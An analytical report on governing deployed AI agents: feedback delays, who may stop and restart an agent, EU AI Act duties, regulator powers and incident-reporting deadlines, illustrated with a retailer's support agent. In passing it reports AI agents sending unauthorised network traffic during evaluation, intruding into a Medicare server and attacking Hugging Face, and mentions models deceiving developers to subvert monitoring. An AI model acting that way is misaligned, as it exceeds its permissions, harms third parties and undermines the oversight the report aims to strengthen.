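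If information is old enough, there may be no safe action left, so a designer needs to know the longest delay that still leaves one in each situation. The guarantee also requires a complete model of what can happen during the delay. A model of pedestrians can use their maximum speed, but it's harder to list everything a retailer's customers might do in two hours.

The same reasoning can still help with narrow rules. Suppose the retailer's agent must never delete an account with an open order, but its order records are two hours old. A customer who had no open order two hours ago may have placed one since, so a strict shield would block every deletion. The retailer can instead block new orders on the account, wait two hours for the records to catch up, and then delete the account if they show no open order.

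### When a request for help comes too late

Sometimes the agent knows about a danger that its supervisor can't see, and can ask her to step in. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) analyses what happens when the supervisor responds one round after the request.

In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see from the floor. On average, the grasp is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Asking for help deducts 100 points. The operator believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects to gain 49 points and lets the robot proceed.

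If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request is evidence of a hazard. An operator who understands this and can respond in time will stop the grasp. In the lagged version, she chooses her response before she sees the request, so the dangerous grasp goes ahead and she learns of the hazard only in time to stop the next attempt.

| Round | Robot never asks | Robot asks, operator responds at once | Robot asks, operator responds one round late |
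|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −840 | −100 | −940 |
| 2 | −840 | −100 | −100 |
| 3 | −840 | −100 | −100 |
| Total | −2,520 | −300 | −1,140 |

The robot doesn't know how much the operator cares about safety, so it can't be sure that she will act on a request. If she can respond at once, asking is worthwhile when there is more than about a 12% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp. With the lag, the threshold is 12% divided by the weight the robot gives each round relative to the one before, so it rises to about 24% if each round counts half as much as the previous one. If there will be no later rounds, asking has only a downside.

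Tong compares a robot that asks with one that never asks and never receives a correction, which is a weak alternative. In the warehouse example, a hazardous grasp topples the rack or drops the item 90% of the time. Either would reveal the hazard to the operator, so she would usually learn little more from a late request. The paper leaves open whether asking is better than learning from the damage. A late request is probably more useful when damage stays hidden, as when a customer takes months to notice that her account is gone.

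The lag is an assumption of the model, and it disappears if the operator can respond in the same round, which a hold allows. If the retailer's agent flags a doubtful deletion but carries it out anyway, a supervisor who reads the flag the next morning can protect later customers but not the one whose account is gone.

### Choosing how quickly to adjust

The retailer can avoid most overcorrection by making smaller changes. If it corrects 30% of the reported distance each week, using figures that are two weeks old, the limit will still settle even when each change has twice the expected effect.

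Alternatively, it can make larger changes and wait for each one to show in the figures. In the first example, the retailer reached the right limit after a single change and went wrong only because it kept changing the limit. If it had changed the limit every three weeks, the next report it acted on would have shown that no further change was needed. Waiting also makes it less serious to misjudge a change's effect by a moderate amount. If each change had 1.5 times the expected effect, the limit would go from $200 to $140, then to $170, and its distance from the right limit would halve each time. But at twice the expected effect, it would alternate between $200 and $120 forever.

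If three weeks is too long to wait, the retailer can keep a list of changes that the reports don't yet reflect and subtract their expected effect from any new correction, much as the shield stores recent commands. If a report shows that the limit was $40 too high, but the retailer has lowered it by $40 since the period the report covers, the retailer should leave the limit alone. The list should include the provider's changes as well as the retailer's.

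Adjusting the limit more often does not make up for old figures. If the retailer changes the limit daily instead of weekly but its figures are still 14 days old, D rises from 2 to 14 and the largest stable correction falls from 62% to about 11%.

Small corrections and patience cannot prevent damage that a fault causes before the next report, so the retailer needs limits that act immediately. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) separates fast controls, such as rate limits and blocks on uncertain actions, from slower decisions about policy, retraining or returning to an earlier model. The paper offers this structure as an illustration and does not claim that it guarantees stability, but it suits the retailer's problem. The payment software can enforce the refund limit and a cap of 150 refunds an hour on every request, without waiting for a report. Managers can change those numbers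 every three weeks, during which the cap allows at most 75,600 refunds. The board can review the acceptable level of losses once a year. If it changed this target every fortnight, managers would still be correcting towards the old target when the new one arrived.

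## Dividing the duties to watch, stop and restart

A cap on refunds helps only if someone can change it when it turns out to be wrong. If the retailer's agent starts reaching its cap at 2 am, the only manager allowed to lower the cap may be asleep, and the provider may have no reason to think anything is wrong. The companies can avoid this by agreeing in advance who will watch the agent, check warnings, stop it provisionally, fix faults and restart it.

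| Duty | Retailer | Provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Refunds, deletions, complaints and warehouse records | Patterns across many operators | Complaints and reports from many companies |
| Verify | Whether a particular refund or deletion was right | Whether the model caused the fault, and who else has it | Whether the companies' accounts are accurate |
| Stop provisionally | Any tool, or the whole agent | The retailer's access, for a limited time, if the retailer doesn't respond | Any system whose companies fail to act |
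| Correct | Instructions, permissions, wrong refunds and lost accounts | The model and its filters | Orders a correction if the companies make none |
| Restart | Decides, after checking its own records | Must first confirm the repair if the fault was in the model | Must agree only if it ordered the stop |

Each company should assign a named employee and a deputy to every duty it holds. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running, though they treat the figure as rough. An expiry date is still a simple precaution, because it stops a forgotten agent without anyone having to notice it.

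### The shortest path from signal to switch

The table follows the principle that whoever can act on a signal fastest should be able to stop the agent, and whoever can verify that the fault is gone should decide when it restarts.

The leak of home addresses (ten an hour, at about $500 each) shows how much the first half of the principle can matter.

| Path | Time until the agent stops | Expected harm |
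|---|---|---|
| The provider's monitor flags the replies and the provider suspends the agent | 15 minutes | $1,250 |
| The provider emails the retailer, which reads the message three hours later and stops the agent | 3 hours 15 minutes | $16,250 |
| The monitor misses the leak, a customer complains after eight hours and the retailer stops the agent | 8 hours 15 minutes | $41,250 |

In the second case, the provider knows about the leak almost immediately but has to wait for the retailer to read its email. Letting the provider suspend the agent would prevent $15,000 of harm.

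The retailer is the first to learn of refunds issued without returned parcels because the provider never sees the warehouse records. If the model runs on Amazon's Bedrock service, the provider may not see the conversations either, and the cloud host may receive the first warning. The companies therefore need to trace how warnings travel for each kind of fault. An affected party can sometimes cut off access too. Services Australia couldn't stop OpenAI's agent, but it could have closed its own portal if it had known about the intrusion.

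### Objections to a provider's stop

A provider may misread what it sees. If the agent deletes 400 accounts in an hour, this could be a serious fault or a clean-up that the retailer planned months ago.

Wang (2026) develops this objection in *Final Authority in AI Governance* with three examples, in which an agent sends a document to an outside firm, changes a live computer system, or grants someone temporary access. In each case, the provider sees a command but doesn't know whether the firm is an approved recipient, what depends on the system, or who may grant an exception. The operator knows these things and usually bears the consequences. Wang concludes that providers should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, while operators should have the final say over particular actions. Where the capability and the action both carry serious risks, both parties should have to agree.

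Wang acknowledges that operators vary in competence and that a provider may be the first to detect a dangerous capability. Wang also helped to develop the type of control system the paper favours, and warns readers about the possible bias. But the paper's main argument is convincing for final decisions. It is weaker against a provisional stop, which only has to last until someone with the missing context answers. If the provider's suspension ends after two hours unless the retailer extends it, a false alarm costs at most $1,000 in lost service. The retailer can also tell the provider about planned clean-ups so that they don't trigger a stop.

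If the suspension ends automatically and the retailer never reads the message, the agent will restart without anyone having checked it. The retailer might accept that risk for refunds. But account deletion should stay disabled until someone responds, because the harm may be permanent and customers can wait a day to close an account.

Commercial interests can also distort the decision. A retailer that counts only its own losses will stop the agent too late, and the provider's incentives may be worse. If the provider earns $20 an hour from the agent and pays for none of the harm, it loses money whenever it stops the agent, though it may fear bad publicity if it doesn't. The contract should therefore state when each company must stop the agent, not just that it may, and who compensates whom for a stop made in good faith.

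A provider's stop can also harm many operators at once. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same model, and each loses $500 an hour when its agent is off. If the warning is true with probability *q*, and a share *f* of the retailers would then be leaking addresses, stopping all the agents is worthwhile when

*q* × *f* × $5,000 > $500

so *q* × *f* must exceed 10%. If the warning is 30% likely to be true and the fault would affect everyone, the provider should stop all the agents. If the fault would affect only one retailer in twenty, it shouldn't, even if the warning is certainly true. It should suspend the affected retailers, or block the faulty function, and leave the rest running. A provider that can only switch off the whole model has no good option when a few of its customers are in trouble.

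Giving several parties a switch also produces more false alarms. If the retailer, the provider and the cloud host each stop the agent wrongly on 1% of days, it will be off on about 11 days a year, instead of about four with a single switch. But the parties will also miss fewer real faults. If each misses 40% of faults, independently of the others, all three together will miss only 6.4%. For address leaks this is probably a good trade, but for refunds the retailer may prefer to keep the only switch.

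### Who may restart the agent

An unnecessary stop interrupts some of the retailer's service, but only until someone competent checks the agent. After an unjustified restart, customers face the same fault again, and staff may be less watchful because they believe someone has fixed it. It therefore makes sense to let one party stop the agent alone but to require verification before it restarts.

Who should verify the repair depends on the fault. If the retailer's instructions misstated the returns policy, the retailer can correct them and test the result itself. If an update to the model caused the agent to confuse customers, only the provider can say whether it has reversed the update, and only the retailer can check that its agent now behaves properly, so both should have to approve the restart.

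Requiring every party to approve every restart would be too strict. If a regulator took two weeks to approve a restart after a false alarm, the retailer would lose $168,000 of service. Its staff would also learn that stopping the agent is very expensive, and they might hesitate to stop it the next time.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the finished system, and the deployer, which is the operator. A retailer that builds its own agent on another company's model may be both the system's provider and its operator.

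The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in this category, which also covers AI in products such as medical devices.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | System provider | Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it safely |
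| 20 | System provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform operators |
| 25 | Anyone who turns a system to a high-risk use | Take on the provider's duties, with help from the original provider |
| 26 | Operator | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, report risks and suspend use |
| 72 | System provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |

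A support agent that pays refunds is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the retailer also let it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Under Article 25, the retailer would then become the provider of the high-risk system, even if it had bought the agent from another company.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the amended article requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system to a high-risk use. Every original provider has a reason to include that statement, so a retailer could end up with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to perform them.

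Article 26 contains the Act's closest equivalent to a provisional stop. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an operator must suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, regard the duty to suspend as absolute, whereas most of an operator's other duties require only appropriate care. Article 26 doesn't specify who decides when the operator may resume use.

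These rules do not yet bind operators. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Late technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. Until the high-risk duties apply, a European retailer's duty to stop such an agent depends mainly on its contracts and on other laws, such as data protection.

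### Must operators carry out the oversight that providers design?

Gardhouse and colleagues identify a possible gap between Articles 14 and 26. A provider must build oversight measures into a high-risk system or specify measures for the operator to implement, but in their reading, the operator doesn't clearly have to implement them. The operator must assign competent people, observe the system and suspend it if a risk appears. It must also follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to setting up complex oversight.

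On this reading, a retailer could assign one trained employee to watch a dashboard and still comply, even if the provider's instructions for the credit agent recommend that two employees review every refusal.

The Act's wording supports a partial reply. Article 26 requires operators to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the instructions. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also leaves them free to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording presupposes that operators will implement the measures, but lets them decide how. Reed and colleagues likewise count competent human oversight among an operator's concrete obligations.

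The reply is fairly strong when the instructions are specific. A retailer told to have two employees review each refusal would struggle to argue that one employee with a dashboard is another way of organising the same measure. The reply is weaker when the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", since almost any arrangement fits that description. No court could have settled the point yet, because Article 26 doesn't apply until December 2027. Providers can reduce the uncertainty by writing exact steps, and operators can agree to those steps in their contracts.

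If the retailer built the credit agent itself, the gap would mostly disappear. As the system's provider, it would have to design the oversight, so it could hardly claim not to know how that oversight works. But it would still depend on the company that made the model, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the information model providers must disclose isn't detailed enough for designing oversight. They also doubt that a stop button is adequate for agents. Someone has to anticipate what should trigger it, and an agent that has already taken irreversible actions may have no safe state to return to.

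Contracts can supply some of the missing information. Reed and colleagues point to British financial rules under which a firm that outsources important work must ensure that its supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data. Suppliers responded by offering standard terms for financial firms. They may resist similar promises about agents, whose failures are harder to predict, and a small retailer has less bargaining power than a bank. It would help if the law required all operators to obtain such terms, because a supplier then couldn't turn to a less demanding customer.

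### What regulators can stop

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems under the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the authorities can carry out unannounced inspections and access documents, datasets and, under some conditions, source code. They can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and ask other companies to block access to it.

These powers are broad but slow. Under Article 79, an authority that finds that a system presents a risk can give the company up to 15 working days to act. An agent leaking ten addresses an hour would leak about 5,000 in that time. If the company does nothing, the authority can impose its own restrictions.

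The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, and ask its provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

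The retailer's support agent may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even though the model it uses is already under supervision. But withdrawing a model is the most extreme way for a provider to stop a system, because it affects every operator in the EU that uses the model. The Commission will probably require withdrawal only for faults in the model itself.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The AI Office now supervises both the model and the system if the same company makes them. If the retailer builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model, so each may have only part of the evidence.

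Staffing limits what regulators can do. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees across six units in late 2025, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models wanted 200. Even 200 would be too few to watch individual agents around the clock. Regulators are better suited to stopping a system when companies refuse to, as in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited OpenAI's ChatGPT over its use of personal data.

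A regulator may also lack power over the part of a system that causes the harm. In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children on the social network X. Press reports from the time give this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to act |
| 9 January | X limits image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers |
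| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing |

A regulator made the first formal demand, X imposed the first restriction, and Indonesia was the first country to block the service. Since xAI owned X, the provider and the operator belonged to the same group and could restrict the service most directly. But they took a week after India's demand to impose a partial limit, and people could still generate images without paying in the separate Grok app. No message had to pass between unrelated companies, so the delay came from the time they took to decide.

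Ofcom could investigate whether X had assessed and reduced the risk that its users would see illegal images. But Reed and colleagues report that Ofcom's powers did not cover the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service. British law regulated the platform where people shared the images, but part of the harm occurred outside that platform.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* could see warnings without waiting for the company to write a report.

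Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the proposal but argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank must pay its supervisor, who can escalate from a question to a warning to an order and, if necessary, block an action. An embedded evaluator can look, warn and perhaps publish, but the laboratory still decides whether to stop the system.

One proposal is to pay evaluators from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute, and to let someone outside the chief executive's control stop a short list of actions: starting very large training runs, releasing especially capable models and letting agents operate outside a test environment. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend. Laboratories would have a right to a quick appeal. The supervisor would publish every override with a name and a reason, and would also record decisions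 not to act.

The last rule addresses the tendency for strong powers to go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and it used many of its powers but never the most severe one. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a stop that has never been used or tested.

Access and authority would not remove every delay. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from agents under evaluation, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July. They worked inside the company, so a lack of access to the evidence didn't cause the delay. An embedded supervisor might have asked harder questions in May, or might have overlooked the same signs.

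The proposal also has legal limits, because a contract binds only the laboratories that sign it, and one that faced an expensive stop could withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore regard contracts as a first step towards legislation. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have an interest in the records they recommend. Nobody has tested the full scheme. It would leave most of the retailer's duties unchanged, because an evaluator at a laboratory would be looking for dangerous models rather than unjustified refunds.

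### Why late discovery weakens a duty

A company has less reason to perform a duty if nobody will find out soon that it was skipped. Suppose the retailer saves $10,000 a month by skipping its checks on deletions. An inspection has a 50% chance of detecting this, and the retailer values each dollar next month at 95 cents today. If the inspection comes after one month, a penalty of about $21,000 is enough to deter the retailer, because a 50% chance of paying that next month is equivalent to losing about $10,000 today.

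If the inspection comes after *n* months, the penalty must be at least

*g* × (1 + *δ* + … + *δ*ⁿ⁻¹) / (*c* × *δ*ⁿ)

where *g* is the monthly saving, *c* is the chance of discovery and *δ* is the monthly discount factor of 0.95.

| Time until inspection | Present value of the savings | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| 3 months | $28,500 | $67,000 |
| 6 months | $53,000 | $144,000 |
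| 12 months | $91,900 | $340,000 |

The penalty rises sixteenfold over the year, mostly because the savings accumulate. A more patient retailer, with a discount factor of 0.99, would still need a penalty of about $256,000 after twelve months. Charging $21,000 for each month of skipped checks wouldn't be enough for the less patient retailer, because the total after twelve months would be only about $253,000.

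Late inspections may also find less evidence. If old logs have disappeared and the chance of discovery falls to 25%, the twelve-month penalty doubles to about $680,000. Few regulators would impose that on a retailer for skipping checks that cost $10,000 a month. Inspecting sooner is more practical, because even a 90% chance of discovery after twelve months would still require a penalty of about $189,000.

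Reed and colleagues argue that companies will prefer not to know about harm when monitoring reveals it too late to prevent it but early enough to prove responsibility. A company with few records can claim ignorance, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself, possibly under several laws at once. A regulator can counter this by penalising companies for missing checks, even when no harm follows, and by reducing penalties for those that promptly report their own faults. The UK's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account.

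Slower information can nevertheless improve incentives, as Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). In their model, partners can't observe each other's effort directly and rely on imperfect signals of it. If the partners care enough about the future, releasing the signals later, in batches, can help them cooperate.

As a simplified example, suppose a careful retailer still has a bad month 20% of the time through bad luck, while one that skips its checks has one 50% of the time. If the regulator penalises each bad month, the penalty must be about $33,300 to outweigh the $10,000 saved by skipping checks. A careful retailer will then pay an average of $6,700 a month in penalties for bad luck.

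Now suppose the regulator releases the results every three months and penalises the retailer only if all three months were bad. This happens to a careful retailer 0.8% of the time, and to one that skips a single month's checks 2% of the time. The penalty must rise to about $833,000, but a careful retailer's average cost falls to about $2,200 a month, because three bad months in a row are much better evidence of carelessness than one.

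This works only if the retailer can pay such a large penalty and doesn't see the results early. If it saw one good month, it would know that the penalty could no longer apply that quarter, and it could skip the remaining checks. But its staff need the same results immediately to catch faults that arise despite careful work. In the model, nobody uses the signals to stop harm in progress, so delaying them doesn't have this drawback. For an agent that can delete accounts, it is safer to release the information at once and accept that a careful company will sometimes pay a penalty.

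### A comparison with automated trading

EU rules for automated trading show what more exact duties could look like. A 2017 regulation, RTS 6, requires investment firms to monitor their trading algorithms in real time and to generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk-control function must monitor the algorithms, so the person who profits from an algorithm isn't the only one watching it. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Trading venues must be able to cancel a firm's orders too, in case the firm's own kill functionality fails.

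By comparison, the AI Act sets no numerical deadline for an operator to detect a fault or suspend a system. A single deadline would be hard to choose for uses as different as hiring and medical devices. Trading firms also have an easier task in some respects, because orders have a standard format and an algorithm's losses show up quickly in prices. The retailer has no comparable signal when its agent deletes the wrong account.

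The retailer can still copy much of the arrangement. It can set its own alert time for each tool and have someone outside the customer-service team watch deletions. The switch that disables the deletion tool should also cancel any queued deletions, as the kill function does.

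## Deadlines for telling the other parties

The retailer can disable its own deletion tool in seconds, but it can't warn the other shops that use the same model, because it doesn't know who they are. The provider knows and can warn them once somebody reports the fault to it. A law or contract can require that report and set a *reporting deadline*, the time a party has to tell another party or an authority about an incident, counted from a stated event.

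### The four elements of a reporting duty

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) divide a reporting duty into four elements. The *addressee* is the body that must receive the report, the *trigger* is the event that activates the duty, the *period* is the time allowed, and the *consequence* is what happens if nobody reports. They argue that a duty missing any of these can't be enforced in practice.

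Suppose the retailer's contract requires it to "promptly inform the provider of serious problems". This clause gives no phone number or inbox, sets no exact deadline, and carries no penalty for staying silent. It also leaves the retailer to decide whether forty deleted accounts are serious. A better clause would require the retailer to phone the provider's on-call engineer within four hours of learning that the agent may have deleted an account without a request, and to pay $1,000 for each day of delay. A flat fine would give a retailer that had already missed the deadline no reason to hurry.

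### What counts as an incident

The trigger depends on how an incident is defined, and definitions differ most over events that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires harm that has already happened.

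SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report some events even if they haven't caused harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But they must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt.

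Definitions based on severity also miss harm spread thinly across many organizations. If the same model wrongly deletes 40 customer accounts at each of 250 shops, 10,000 customers lose their records, but each shop may reasonably conclude it has nothing serious to report. Schwab and colleagues found no rule requiring anyone to combine reports from several providers or compare the same failure across models.

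### The deadlines in law

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Clock starts when | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
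| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models that signed it | The EU's AI Office | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
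| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | An office in the state's financial regulator | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | National cyber response team or authority | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and one month after that notice for a final report |

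Article 73 will not apply until the postponed high-risk duties do, in December 2027 at the earliest. The code sets deadlines in days where another part of the Act only requires providers of the most capable models to report "without undue delay."

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table lists the starting event that the state governor's office gave when it announced the final agreement in December 2025. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the 72 hours started earlier, as soon as a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Developers would be wise to plan for the earlier start, since determining what happened may take weeks.

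### When the clock starts

Suppose the retailer's credit agent, which is high-risk, begins unlawfully refusing applicants from some ethnic groups. Staff notice after 30 days, take another 10 to establish that the agent is the cause, and report it 15 days after that.

| Arrangement | Days from the first refusal to the report |
|---|---|
| 15 days, counted from the established cause | 55 |
| 5 days, counted from the established cause | 45 |
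| 15 days, counted from the day staff notice | 45 |
| 15 days from the established cause, with weekly checks so that staff notice after 7 days | 32 |
| 15 days from the day staff notice, with the same weekly checks | 22 |

Moving the starting event forward saves as much time as cutting the deadline by two-thirds, and weekly checks save more than either.

Article 73 ties reporting to two events. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the operator becoming aware of the serious incident. The 15-day deadline appears to limit how long a provider can spend verifying the link, but a serious incident is by definition one that the AI system led to, so a company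 could argue that it isn't aware of one until it knows its system was involved. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises the rule in a way that supports this argument, stating that the deadlines begin once a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a link or its reasonable likelihood.

Because the standard is "reasonable likelihood", a provider may not wait for proof. The Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, also treats an indirect causal link as enough, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. For example, an AI system might supply an incorrect medical analysis, and a doctor who relies on it might harm a patient.

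Under either reading, detection can take any length of time. Legislators could limit this by counting the deadline from when a careful company would have known. For example, American health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. Such a rule could lead to disputes about what diligence requires, but it would prevent a company from gaining time by not looking.

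The deadline may start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider doesn't yet know about it. If the retailer bought the credit agent from another company and takes 12 days to mention the refusals, the provider may have only three days left to investigate and report. The Act requires operators of high-risk systems to inform the provider "immediately", but a contract that sets a limit in hours would protect the provider better.

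### The Medicare dates under each clock

Probably none of the rules in the table obliged OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion of 19 June, which it had documented by 12 August, any sooner than its email of 10 September:

- Article 73 didn't yet apply, and the agent was neither a high-risk system nor acting in the EU.
- OpenAI has signed the EU code, but the agent was part of an internal evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raises the same doubt about the model that OpenAI blamed for its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
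- California's law covers OpenAI, but nobody died or was injured, and the intrusion doesn't resemble the other events on its list.
- New York's law wasn't in force, and it uses California's definition.
- NIS2 protects services in the EU.

Australian law offered little more. Australia's privacy rules require notice of serious breaches of personal information, but the Medicare site held aggregate figures. Schwab and colleagues found only two Australian provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, and neither binds the company that built the model.

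The periods in these laws can still serve as a yardstick. The table gives the last day for a report under four of them.

| Period | Counted from the intrusion | Counted from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20 June | 13 August |
| 72 hours | 22 June | 15 August |
| 5 days | 24 June | 17 August |
| 15 days | 4 July | 27 August |

OpenAI's email would have missed all eight deadlines. But if the deadlines were counted from the end of the company's investigation, and the investigation ended on 9 September, the email would have met them all.

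The AI-specific rules in the table are designed to inform authorities, and none sets a deadline for telling the affected party. A report to the AI Office or to California's emergency managers would have prompted Services Australia to examine its server only if an official had passed it on. NIS2 requires organisations to tell their customers about some incidents without undue delay, but it does not specify a number of hours.

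### An early notice or a complete report

A company that reports only once has to choose between reporting quickly and reporting accurately. Sending a short notice first and adding details later avoids that choice.

Suppose the provider suspects that an update is making the retailer's agent leak addresses, which would cause $5,000 of harm an hour. The provider needs 72 hours to investigate. If it sends an early notice, the retailer can settle the question from its own logs in six hours, for $600 in staff time. When the suspicion is correct, the early notice prevents 66 hours of leaks, or $330,000 of harm, so the notice is worth sending if the suspicion is more than about 0.2% likely to be correct. The threshold for stopping the agent in the earlier example was 10%. Telling someone about a doubtful warning costs much less than acting on it, so a provider shouldn't wait to send notice until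 it is confident enough to stop the agent.

But recipients can check only so many notices. An employee who works 160 hours a month and spends six on each notice can check about 26. If 40 arrive every month, the backlog grows by 14 a month, and after half a year a new notice will wait more than three months. Senders can reduce the delay by sending urgent notices through a separate channel and stating in the first line what the recipient should check. A public tip-off address, like the one OpenAI used in the Medicare case, is a poor place for an urgent message.

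Lawyers often object that an early notice will look like an admission if the case reaches court. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability. India has proposed going further, with a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of a penalty. Too much protection would let a negligent company escape responsibility by reporting itself, so a sensible rule would protect the notice but leave the underlying negligence open to challenge.

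The first notice doesn't need to be public or name a cause. This weakens the further objection that early notices are often wrong. The provider may blame its update when the retailer's software is at fault, and the notice may damage an innocent company if it becomes public. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning mainly has to state whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. An assessment of severity follows at 72 hours. The AI Act also allows an incomplete first report, as Taylor Wessing notes.

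An early notice is clearly better for faults that may still be causing damage. A complete report makes more sense when the fault is over and the recipient can only learn from it, because waiting an extra two weeks then does little harm.

### A 24-hour duty to a security agency

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much stricter duty for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, its provider would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. The argument might rest on the claim that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit a software weakness. An incident would be any event that weakens such a claim. The provider would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

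The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modelled these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

The trigger is the most original part of the proposal. It covers near misses, which the EU's definition leaves out, and the provider knows in advance which evidence would count against it. But the provider also writes the case. Few events will contradict a case that makes only a few vague claims, so a careful provider that makes fifty precise claims will have far more to report. The agency would therefore need to review the cases before release to keep careful providers from looking more dangerous than the others.

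Precise claims could also swamp the agency with reports. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents alone raised roughly seven alerts a day. Most would presumably not weaken a security case, but somebody would have to decide whether each one did within 24 hours. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker here because AI systems can hold millions of conversations a day, and reactors have nothing equivalent.

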